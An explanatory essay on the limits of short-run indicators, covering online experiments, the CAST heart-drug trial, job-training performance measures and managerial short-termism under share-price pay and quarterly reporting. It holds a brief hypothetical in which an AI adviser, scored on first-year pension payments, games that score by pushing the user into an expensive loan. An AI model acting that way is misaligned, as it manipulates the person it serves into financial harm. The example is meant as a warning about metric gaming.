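Internet companies have far more experiments to learn from. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their standard problem is to use a week of clicks and likes to predict how a change will affect the number of daily users six months later. Most participants thought changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. They also thought the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself, was often hard to beat. In Riverside, that surrogate would have correctly shown that the programme helped, but not by how much.

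*PROXIMA* (2026) describes a Netflix check on 1,098 test groups from 200 experiments. Predictions from 14 days of data were consistent with results after 63 days 95% of the time. But when the early data favoured launching a change, the later results supported the launch only 79% of the time. The overall figure is probably higher because many changes do very little, and neither the early nor the later data supports launching those. Sixty-three days is also a short period for measuring long-run effects.

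In the exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list, lower quality raised the early measurement but lowered the later one. Facebook stopped using some of its measures of quality, including one for clickbait, when it ranked posts for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

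### Heart drugs that improved the wrong number

Medicine has a much worse example. Doctors knew that patients who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, compared the drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress.

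Researchers stopped giving both drugs in 1989. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Two-thirds of the deaths came from disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early, in 1992, because more patients were dying on it.

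Invented figures that add up to the trial's death rates show how this can happen. Suppose that without a drug, 5% of patients with many extra heartbeats die, compared with 2% of those with few. Half the placebo group has many extra heartbeats, and the drug reduces that share to 10%.

| | Share with many extra beats | Deaths predicted from extra beats | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Placebo** | 50% | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5% | 3.5% |
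| **Drug** | 10% | 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3% | 8.3% |

The prediction is wrong because in this example the drug also adds six percentage points to everyone's risk of death by some other route. Extra beats still predict death among patients on the drug, since 11% of those with many die, compared with 8% of those with few. A researcher who looked only at that correlation would find it both with and without the drug and see nothing wrong. But among patients with few extra beats, 2% die without the drug and 8% die with it. If surrogacy held, those two rates would be equal.

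Doctors may since have overcorrected. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they applied the trial's result to people with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. This is another comparability problem, this time in concluding that the drug is harmful.

### When someone tries to raise the indicator

A researcher who only measures a short-run indicator does not change the programme to raise it, but someone rewarded for raising the indicator looks for whatever raises it most, and that may have little to do with the long-run outcome.

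Athey and colleagues use the example of an advertiser that treats clicks as a surrogate for sales. Suppose 10% of the people who see its informative advert click on it, and 20% of those who click buy the product, so 2% of viewers buy. The advertiser concludes that a click is worth 0.2 sales and asks its designers for more clicks. They produce a clickbait advert that 40% of viewers click. At 0.2 sales per click, 8% of viewers would buy, but only 1% of those who click do, which is 0.4% of viewers.

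The rule was accurate for the old advert. But among people who clicked, the chance of buying now depends on which advert they saw (20% for one and 1% for the other). Surrogacy rules out this dependence, which arose because the designers were aiming for clicks. A second surrogate, such as time spent on the website, would probably reduce the error, just as using several tests makes it harder for a school to teach to the test. But designers can also learn to keep people on a website.

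Sigerson and colleagues give an even simpler case, which they call "metric gaming". A company notices that changes which raise activity on day 7 also tend to raise it on day 60. A team then starts sending users a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer helps much in predicting activity on day 60.

Governments have also tried paying for short-run indicators. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the US government rewarded local training centres with bigger budgets if enough trainees had jobs and good wages when they left or 13 weeks later. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) compared such measures with the programme's effects over 18 and 30 months, using a randomised trial at 16 centres. The measures didn't predict the effects, and in some cases were negatively related to them. An earlier paper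 by the same economists, *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), suggests one reason. Good training can encourage people to go back to school, which lowers their earnings for a while and raises them later. A centre that encouraged this would score worse on the 13-week measures.

Early employment worked very well as an indicator in Riverside but very badly here, and one important difference is the comparison group. Athey and colleagues compared people in the programme with similar people outside it, while the government looked only at the trainees. A centre whose trainees would mostly have found work anyway might score 80% and achieve nothing. Another might raise employment from 30% to 50% but score lower. Heckman and colleagues call picking trainees for their likely scores *cream skimming*. They found that it did little harm to the programme's efficiency, partly because the gains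 from training were similar across most levels of earnings, but the scores still created bad incentives.

*A General Test of Gaming* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) proposes comparing how closely a measure tracks an organisation's real goal before and after the organisation starts rewarding performance on that measure. A weaker correlation afterwards suggests that people are gaming the measure, and the paper's data from a public-sector organisation fitted this pattern. Immediate user ratings seem to lose value in the same way once developers train an assistant on them.

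Optimizing a surrogate index can work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to decide which customers a company should target, and checked the results against revenue after 18 months. Choosing customers by the index worked better than the company's existing practice, while choosing them by their revenue in the first one to six months made no detectable difference. However, the study used the index to choose whom to target, and an optimizer free to invent new ways to raise the index would have more ways to do so without improving the long-term outcome.

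An AI assistant would have a lot of freedom to influence a short-run indicator. Suppose a developer scores Priya's adviser with a formula that predicts her wealth at 67 from how much she pays into her pension in the first year. The adviser can't raise its score through flattery, and nothing that happens after the first year can change it. But the adviser can influence her payments during that year, and it could score very well by persuading her to take out an expensive loan and put the money into her pension, even though this would leave her poorer at 67.

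The developer would eventually notice if it followed some customers to retirement, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. They add that even a few such experiments are very useful for checking an index. However, teams usually stop a test early when a change is obviously harmful. Companies' existing long-run records therefore contain few harmful changes and are least useful for checking whether an index would detect one.

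## Share prices and managerial short-termism

Companies that pay their managers in shares also rely on a short-run indicator. Suppose Marta runs a listed company and is about to sell some of her shares. Her score is the share price on the day she sells, and nothing that happens to the company afterwards can change what she gets for those shares. Investors set the price by trading, and in principle they base it on all the company's future profits.

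Since at least the 1980s, people have worried that tying managers' pay to the share price causes *short-termism*, in which managers give up long-run value to improve a result that will be measured soon. The worry may seem odd, because the share price should already reflect the company's long-run value.

### How much of a price lies more than ten years ahead

A share is worth the future profits it will bring, with later profits counting for less. Let *E* be next year's profit, *g* its yearly growth and *r* the yearly return that investors require. A company that pays out all its profits is then worth

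*E*/(1 + *r*) + *E*(1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)² + … = *E*/(*r* − *g*)

The fraction of this value that comes after year *T* is ((1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*))ᵀ. The table uses a required return of 8% and a profit of $1 next year.

| Yearly growth in profit | Value today | Part from after year 10 | Part from after year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−5%** | $7.69 | 28% | 2% |
| **0%** | $12.50 | 46% | 10% |
| **5%** | $33.33 | 75% | 43% |

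Three-quarters of the growing company's value comes from profits more than ten years away. Even a company that will earn nothing for ten years can be worth more than the company that earns a steady $1 a year from next year on. If it earns $1 in year 11 and 5% more each year after that, it is worth $15.44 today.

A manager who wants a high share price today has a reason to invest for the distant future. Suppose Marta can spend $1 million this year on research that will bring in $5 million in 15 years. At 8% a year, the $5 million is worth about $1.58 million now, so the company's value should rise by about $580,000 as soon as investors learn of the project. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that even someone who holds a share for only a few days gains from a long-run investment, because the price rises long before the investment pays off.

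All this depends on investors learning about the project and judging it correctly.

### Why managers shift profits when nobody is fooled

In the model in Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), managers who care about the share price damage their companies even though the market is never fooled. Stein's result contradicted some economists' view that such managers can't be short-sighted. They had argued that the market is hard to fool, so inflating this year's profit at the company's expense would only lower the price. Michael Jensen took this view in 1986 and blamed short-sighted management on managers who hold too few shares or misunderstand what moves the price.

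Each year's profit in the model has a lasting part, which drifts slowly, and a temporary part, such as a one-off order. Neither the manager nor the investors can tell the two apart, so investors treat any surprise as partly lasting and revise their forecasts for every later year. The manager can secretly "borrow" from next year's profit. For example, Marta could send fewer engineers to help existing customers, which saves money now but loses orders later. The company loses more next year than it gains this year, and each extra dollar she borrows costs the company more than the last.

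Suppose, in a simplified version, that investors treat 16% of any surprise in profit as lasting. At a required return of 8%, an extra $1 a year forever is worth $12.50, so each surprise dollar of profit raises the company's market value by 0.16 × $12.50 = $2. Marta can shift *b* million dollars of profit into this year, which costs the company *b*²/2 million dollars. She puts a weight of 0.2 on the company's market value and 0.8 on its true value, perhaps because she will sell a fifth of her shares now and keep the rest.

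If investors expect her to shift *e*, the surprise is *b* − *e*, and her payoff is

0.2 × 2(*b* − *e*) − 0.8 × *b*²/2 = 0.4(*b* − *e*) − 0.4*b*²

She can't change what investors expect, so she chooses *b* to make 0.4*b* − 0.4*b*² as large as possible. The best choice is 0.5.

| Marta's payoff | Investors expect no shift | Investors expect a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **She shifts nothing** | 0 | −0.2 |
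| **She shifts 0.5** | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Shifting 0.5 leaves the manager 0.1 better off in both columns. Investors can work this out too, so they expect the shift and subtract it from the profit she reports. The shift therefore doesn't raise the share price, but the company still loses 0.5²/2 = 0.125, or $125,000. If investors also allow for that loss, the price ends up lower than if nobody had shifted anything.

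Marta would prefer the outcome in the top left corner of the table, but she can't reach it. If investors trusted her to shift nothing, she would gain by shifting 0.5, and investors know this. If she alone stopped, they would still subtract 0.5 and take her honest profit as a sign of a bad year. Stein compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, where two people would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by defecting.

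Flattered raters and customers misled about a television gave bad scores because they were wrong. The investors here are right about Marta's company. Profit even remains as good an indicator as before, unlike the advertiser's clicks, because investors know exactly how much to subtract. An accurate scorer is therefore no guarantee of good behaviour if the person being scored can secretly influence the evidence. (MONA's rule against using market prices as approval deals with a different problem.)

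The company's loss grows quickly as the weight on the share price increases. If that weight is *w*, Marta shifts 2*w*/(1 − *w*). When *w* is 0.1, she shifts 0.22 and the company loses about $25,000, and when *w* is 0.5, she shifts 2 and the company loses $2 million.

### What investors can't see

Now suppose investors can see how much profit Marta shifts and what it costs. They ignore the extra profit and value the company *b*²/2 lower, so her payoff is −*b*²/2 whatever weight she puts on the price. She does best by shifting nothing, even if she plans to sell every share tomorrow. The harm in the model comes from her interest in today's price combined with investors' inability to see the shifting and its cost.

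Stein expects managers to protect spending on factories and equipment, which investors can easily identify in the accounts. He worries more about investments that look like ordinary costs, or that managers can cut in a way that looks like higher income. A company that keeps its prices low for a few years to win loyal customers is investing in them, but its accounts show only low profits. Accountants list research separately partly to help investors recognize it as investment, though no accounting rule can separate every investment from running costs.

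His one case study concerns the chip maker Analog Devices, which set up a subsidiary in 1980 to finance small technology firms. Until 1985, Analog's reported profits excluded those firms' losses. A change in accounting standards that year forced the company to include them, and over the next three years the losses averaged 18% of its profits. Its new investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while spending on its own research kept growing. This is only one company, and investors could have allowed for the new expenses because Analog reported them on a separate line.

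Investors may be misled even when they can see exactly how much a company invests. If Marta cuts her research budget by $1 million, they can read the new figure but may not know whether she had a good project to spend the money on. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist explain in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* that managers can then underinvest to make the company look more profitable than it is.

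### What executives say

The best-known evidence comes from *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), a study based on surveys and interviews of more than 400 executives. Of these, 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to make profits vary less from one period to the next (smoothing earnings). They preferred this to adjusting profits through permitted accounting choices.

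*Survey Finds Profit Pressure Is Leading to Poor Decisions*, a press report, gives more results from the survey, which went to financial executives in late 2003 and drew 401 replies. More than half said they would delay a project to meet an earnings target, even if they knew the project would be profitable. About 80% said they would cut research, advertising or maintenance when the harm would come only later.

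The executives reported what they would do, and the survey couldn't measure how much value they gave up. The 78% includes anyone willing to sacrifice even a small amount. But people seldom exaggerate their own bad management, so the figures probably don't overstate how common the practice is.

### Listed companies and private ones

Another approach is to compare companies that have a share price with companies that don't. Asker and colleagues matched private American firms with listed firms of similar size in the same industries, using more than 400,000 yearly observations of the private firms from 2001 to 2011. The owners of a private firm often run it themselves and can't easily sell, so they have less reason to care how profitable it looks this year.

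The private firms invested substantially more than similar listed firms, and their investment rose about four times as much when their opportunities improved.

Managers of listed firms may simply be lazier, since owners watch them less closely. The team therefore checked how strongly each industry's share prices react to news about profits. In Stein's model, managers gain nothing from inflating profits that investors ignore. In industries where prices didn't react, listed and private firms responded equally to new opportunities. The stronger the reaction, the less the listed firms responded, while the private firms' behaviour stayed the same, which laziness alone wouldn't explain.

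However, owners choose whether to list a company, so listed and unlisted firms may differ in ways that matching on size and industry misses. The team got similar results when it followed firms whose listing status changed, but a company may go public just after finishing a burst of investment.

### When the boss's shares vest

Comparing a company with itself at different times avoids some of these problems. Companies usually give chief executives shares and options that they can't sell for several years. These *vest* when the restriction ends. Boards set most vesting dates years in advance, so a chief executive with a lot of shares vesting this quarter has an unusually strong interest in this quarter's price, for reasons that have little to do with how the business is doing.

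In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) studied 26,724 quarters of data on American chief executives, using pay data from 2006 to 2010. Shares and options worth $785,000 vested in an average quarter, although nothing vested in 62% of quarters. The researchers then compared quarters in which the amount vesting differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation.

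| | Change when more vests |
|---|---|
| **Chief executive's share sales** | Up $140,000, or 16% of the average |
| **Growth in research and capital spending** | Down 0.2% of the company's assets, at a yearly rate |
| **The same fall for a company of median size** | About $1.8 million a year |

The fall in investment equals 11% of the typical ratio of investment to assets. In quarters when more of the chief executive's equity vested, companies were also more likely to publish optimistic profit guidance, and chief executives tended to sell shares just afterwards. Profits were then more likely to beat analysts' forecasts by a narrow margin, but no more likely to beat them by a wide one.

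The cuts may have been good for the companies, since some managers spend too much and a personal interest in the share price could make them drop wasteful projects. Edmans and colleagues looked for other signs of a drive for efficiency, such as lower operating costs relative to sales, and found none. They also considered whether boards schedule vesting for quarters with poor investment opportunities. Few boards could foresee such a quarter years ahead, and the result held for grants at least two years old. A separate study they cite found that investment also fell when a change in accounting rules led some companies to bring vesting forward.

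These tests make harmful cuts the most likely explanation but don't prove that the cuts reduced long-run value. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, treats that as a separate difficulty, because even if pay causes an action, it is hard to show that the action was short-sighted. The effect may also be limited, since the average chief executive held $5.7 million in unvested shares and options, about seven times what vested in a quarter, and would lose money on them by badly damaging the company.

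The economist Stephen Terry compared companies whose profits just met analysts' forecasts with companies that just missed them. Research spending grew more slowly at the companies that just met them, as one would expect if some had cut research to meet the forecast. Managers who just missed earned less. In Terry's model of the whole economy, the pressure to meet forecasts slows growth a little, but it also stops some managers from spending the company's money for their own benefit.

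### Cancer trials and the length of a patent

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied cancer research, where some projects take much longer than others. Trials of drugs for late-stage cancer can be short, because researchers soon find out whether patients live longer. Trials of treatments for early-stage cancer, or of ways to prevent cancer, take far longer. Budish and colleagues found several kinds of evidence that private companies favour the short projects, and judged that the years of life at stake were probably worth a great deal.

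Managers' impatience is one possible reason companies favor drugs with shorter trials, and limited patent terms are another. Companies usually apply for a patent before the trials. If the patent runs for 20 years from the application, a drug that needs a 3-year trial has up to 17 years of protected sales, and one that needs a 15-year trial has up to 5. Even a perfectly patient owner would choose the first if the drugs were otherwise equally profitable. The American Economic Association's *Long clinical trials may skew the research agenda for drug companies* also gives short-term corporate thinking and limited patents as two separate causes, so the study is weaker evidence about managers than the work on vesting.

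The two causes call for different remedies, because longer vesting does nothing about patents. Budish and colleagues analyse changes to patents, targeted research subsidies, and trials that measure success by surrogates instead of survival. Surrogates would shorten the trials but can mislead, as they did with the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats but killed patients.

### The case against

The economist Steven Kaplan points out that people have complained about corporate short-termism for decades. If American companies had neglected the long run since about 1980, their profits would have suffered by now. Instead, profits have been high by historical standards. Kaplan adds that if listed companies kept passing up good long-run projects, venture capital and private equity funds could make exceptional returns by taking them on, but he finds little sign of such returns.

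Mark Roe, a law professor, also looks at the whole economy. American companies' research spending has not been falling, and rich countries where stock markets matter less don't invest more in equipment. When he wrote, the five most valuable American companies were technology firms such as Amazon and Apple, all known for long-run investment. Both men also note that investors pay high prices for young companies that have never made a profit, which would make no sense if investors cared only about the current quarter.

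That last point is good evidence that investors can look far ahead. It is weaker evidence about how Marta behaves, as Stein had already argued in reply to Jensen. Investors can learn almost nothing about a biotechnology firm's future from its current profit, so they barely react to it and the manager gains little by inflating it. Stein had heard a joke among analysts of technology start-ups that they didn't worry about current earnings until those turned positive. If investors treated 1% of a surprise as lasting instead of 16%, Marta would shift about 0.03 instead of 0.5, and the loss would almost disappear. Investors can learn much more from an established manufacturer's profits, so its managers face more pressure.

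Managers of unprofitable companies may also inflate some other figure. Aghion and Stein (2008) study companies that must choose between growing faster and earning more on each sale, while investors change their minds about which of the two to reward. A manager who wants a high share price when investors favor growth could sign up customers at a loss. The manager would still be acting wastefully to raise the price, even though it would then depend on profits decades away.

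Share prices usually rise when companies announce new investments. This is consistent with short-termism, although critics have also cited it as evidence that managers have no reason to avoid investing. Suppose a project should go ahead if it returns more than 8% a year, but short-sighted managers accept only projects that return more than 12%. Investors then learn from each announcement that the company has found an unusually good project, so the price goes up, but they never hear about the projects returning 10% that managers turned down.

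Kaplan and Roe seem right that short-termism has not ruined American business, but their evidence can't rule out a moderate loss. If short-termism lowered listed companies' profits by 2%, nobody could detect the loss in national statistics, because profits vary far more than that for other reasons. The study of vesting could detect an effect of $1.8 million in a company with assets of $856 million because it compared each company with itself. Overall, the evidence suggests that many established companies give up some worthwhile investment to improve the profits they report, and that the loss to each is usually small. It gives much less reason to think that investors ignore the distant future.

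### Paying managers later

Longer vesting periods reduce the weight that managers put on today's share price. In the simplified model, halving the weight Marta puts on it from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the company's loss by about 80%.

Spreading out the vesting dates also helps, because large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. If Marta puts a weight of 0.5 on the price in the one quarter when most of her shares vest, and none in other quarters, the company loses $2 million. If she instead puts a weight of 0.05 on the price in each of ten quarters, it loses about $5,500 in each, or $55,000 in total.

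Edmans and colleagues cite a study of shareholder votes by Flammer and Bansal, which found that proposals to make executives' pay more long-term improved companies' long-run performance. But they also cite a theoretical argument that unvested shares could worsen short-termism, because managers who lose those shares if they are fired may go to greater lengths to look successful now.

Later vesting also leaves most of the future unmeasured. When profits grow by 5% a year and investors require 8%, profits from the next five years make up only 13% of a company's value today. If Marta has to wait five years to sell, her price will still depend mainly on forecasts, and investors may still be unable to see how well she treats her customers. They will at least know whether the customers she neglected this year went elsewhere, but a five-year wait changes little when harm takes twenty years to appear.

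Waiting also has drawbacks. Marta's pay will depend more on things she can't control, such as a recession in year four, so she may demand higher pay. She also has five more years to influence the share price, either by improving the company or by finding new ways to make it look better than it is.

### Reporting twice a year

Another proposal is to make companies publish their results less often. A manager who reports every quarter may postpone a training course from March to April to improve the first-quarter figures. If she reports every six months, that delay doesn't change her published profit. But she can still raise first-half profit by postponing a course from June to July, and investors know less about the company between reports.

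In May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. The proposal, *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), reviews what happened when the United States and other countries changed their reporting rules.

| Change in the rules | What studies found about managers' decisions |
|---|---|
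| **United States, 1950–1970:** yearly reports, then half-yearly, then quarterly | Investment fell by an economically large amount, and innovation also declined |
| **European Union:** half-yearly to quarterly | Companies did more to improve their figures by overproducing and cutting optional spending |
| **Britain, 2007:** quarterly statements became compulsory | No statistically significant effect on investment |
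| **Singapore:** quarterly reports for companies above a certain size | No sign of short-sighted investment around the threshold, but smaller firms lost value |

Britain began requiring quarterly reports in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. The number of analysts following companies rose after 2007, and companies that stopped quarterly reporting after 2014 without publishing anything in its place lost analysts. The British experience gives investors a reason to want quarterly reports and offers little support for the idea that they cause underinvestment.

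The British evidence is a weak test of Stein's model, though. The British statements had to describe important events and the company's general position, but many contained no figures for sales or profits, so managers had little to gain by inflating those numbers. American quarterly reports contain full financial statements, so their effect on managers could be larger. The early American evidence fits this, but it comes from a time when investors had far fewer ways to learn about companies, and the SEC warns against drawing firm conclusions from it.

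Quarterly reporting also has benefits that a study of investment would miss. One American study of the years 1951 to 1973 found that more frequent reports narrowed the gap between what different investors knew and reduced the return they demanded. A lower required return makes distant profits worth more. In the example of the company growing at 5%, raising the required return from 8% to 8.5% would cut its value from $33.33 to $28.57. If less frequent reporting raised the required return even slightly, the loss could outweigh a modest gain from less short-sighted management.

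The American proposal would let companies choose whether to file quarterly reports. The SEC estimates that a company that stopped filing them would save about $198,000 a year in direct costs. It could still publish its quarterly results voluntarily. In 2024, larger companies voluntarily issued an earnings press release with 92% of their quarterly and annual reports. If they kept doing so every quarter, their managers would feel much the same pressure. The SEC also doubts that the change would affect investments meant to pay off in five or ten years, and suggests that how executives are paid may matter more.

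The comment period ended on 6 July 2026. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients. Keep It Quarterly, which campaigns against the change, puts the number of comments above 200,000 and the share opposed at 99% in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). It also says that the SEC's chairman thinks the letters reflect a misunderstanding and that the agency intends to go ahead. Zach (2026), in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent*, says no other federal rule proposal has met so much opposition. The SEC had not adopted the rule by the end of October.

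Longer vesting gives managers less reason to exploit what investors can't see, but it doesn't let investors see more of what managers do. Neither does half-yearly reporting, which could leave them seeing less. Stein's model suggests a third remedy, which is to publish more about spending that pays off late. Marta's company could report what it spends on helping existing customers and how many of them order again. Investors could then tell a year of neglect from a year of good business, though Marta could still find other spending to cut that the report leaves out.
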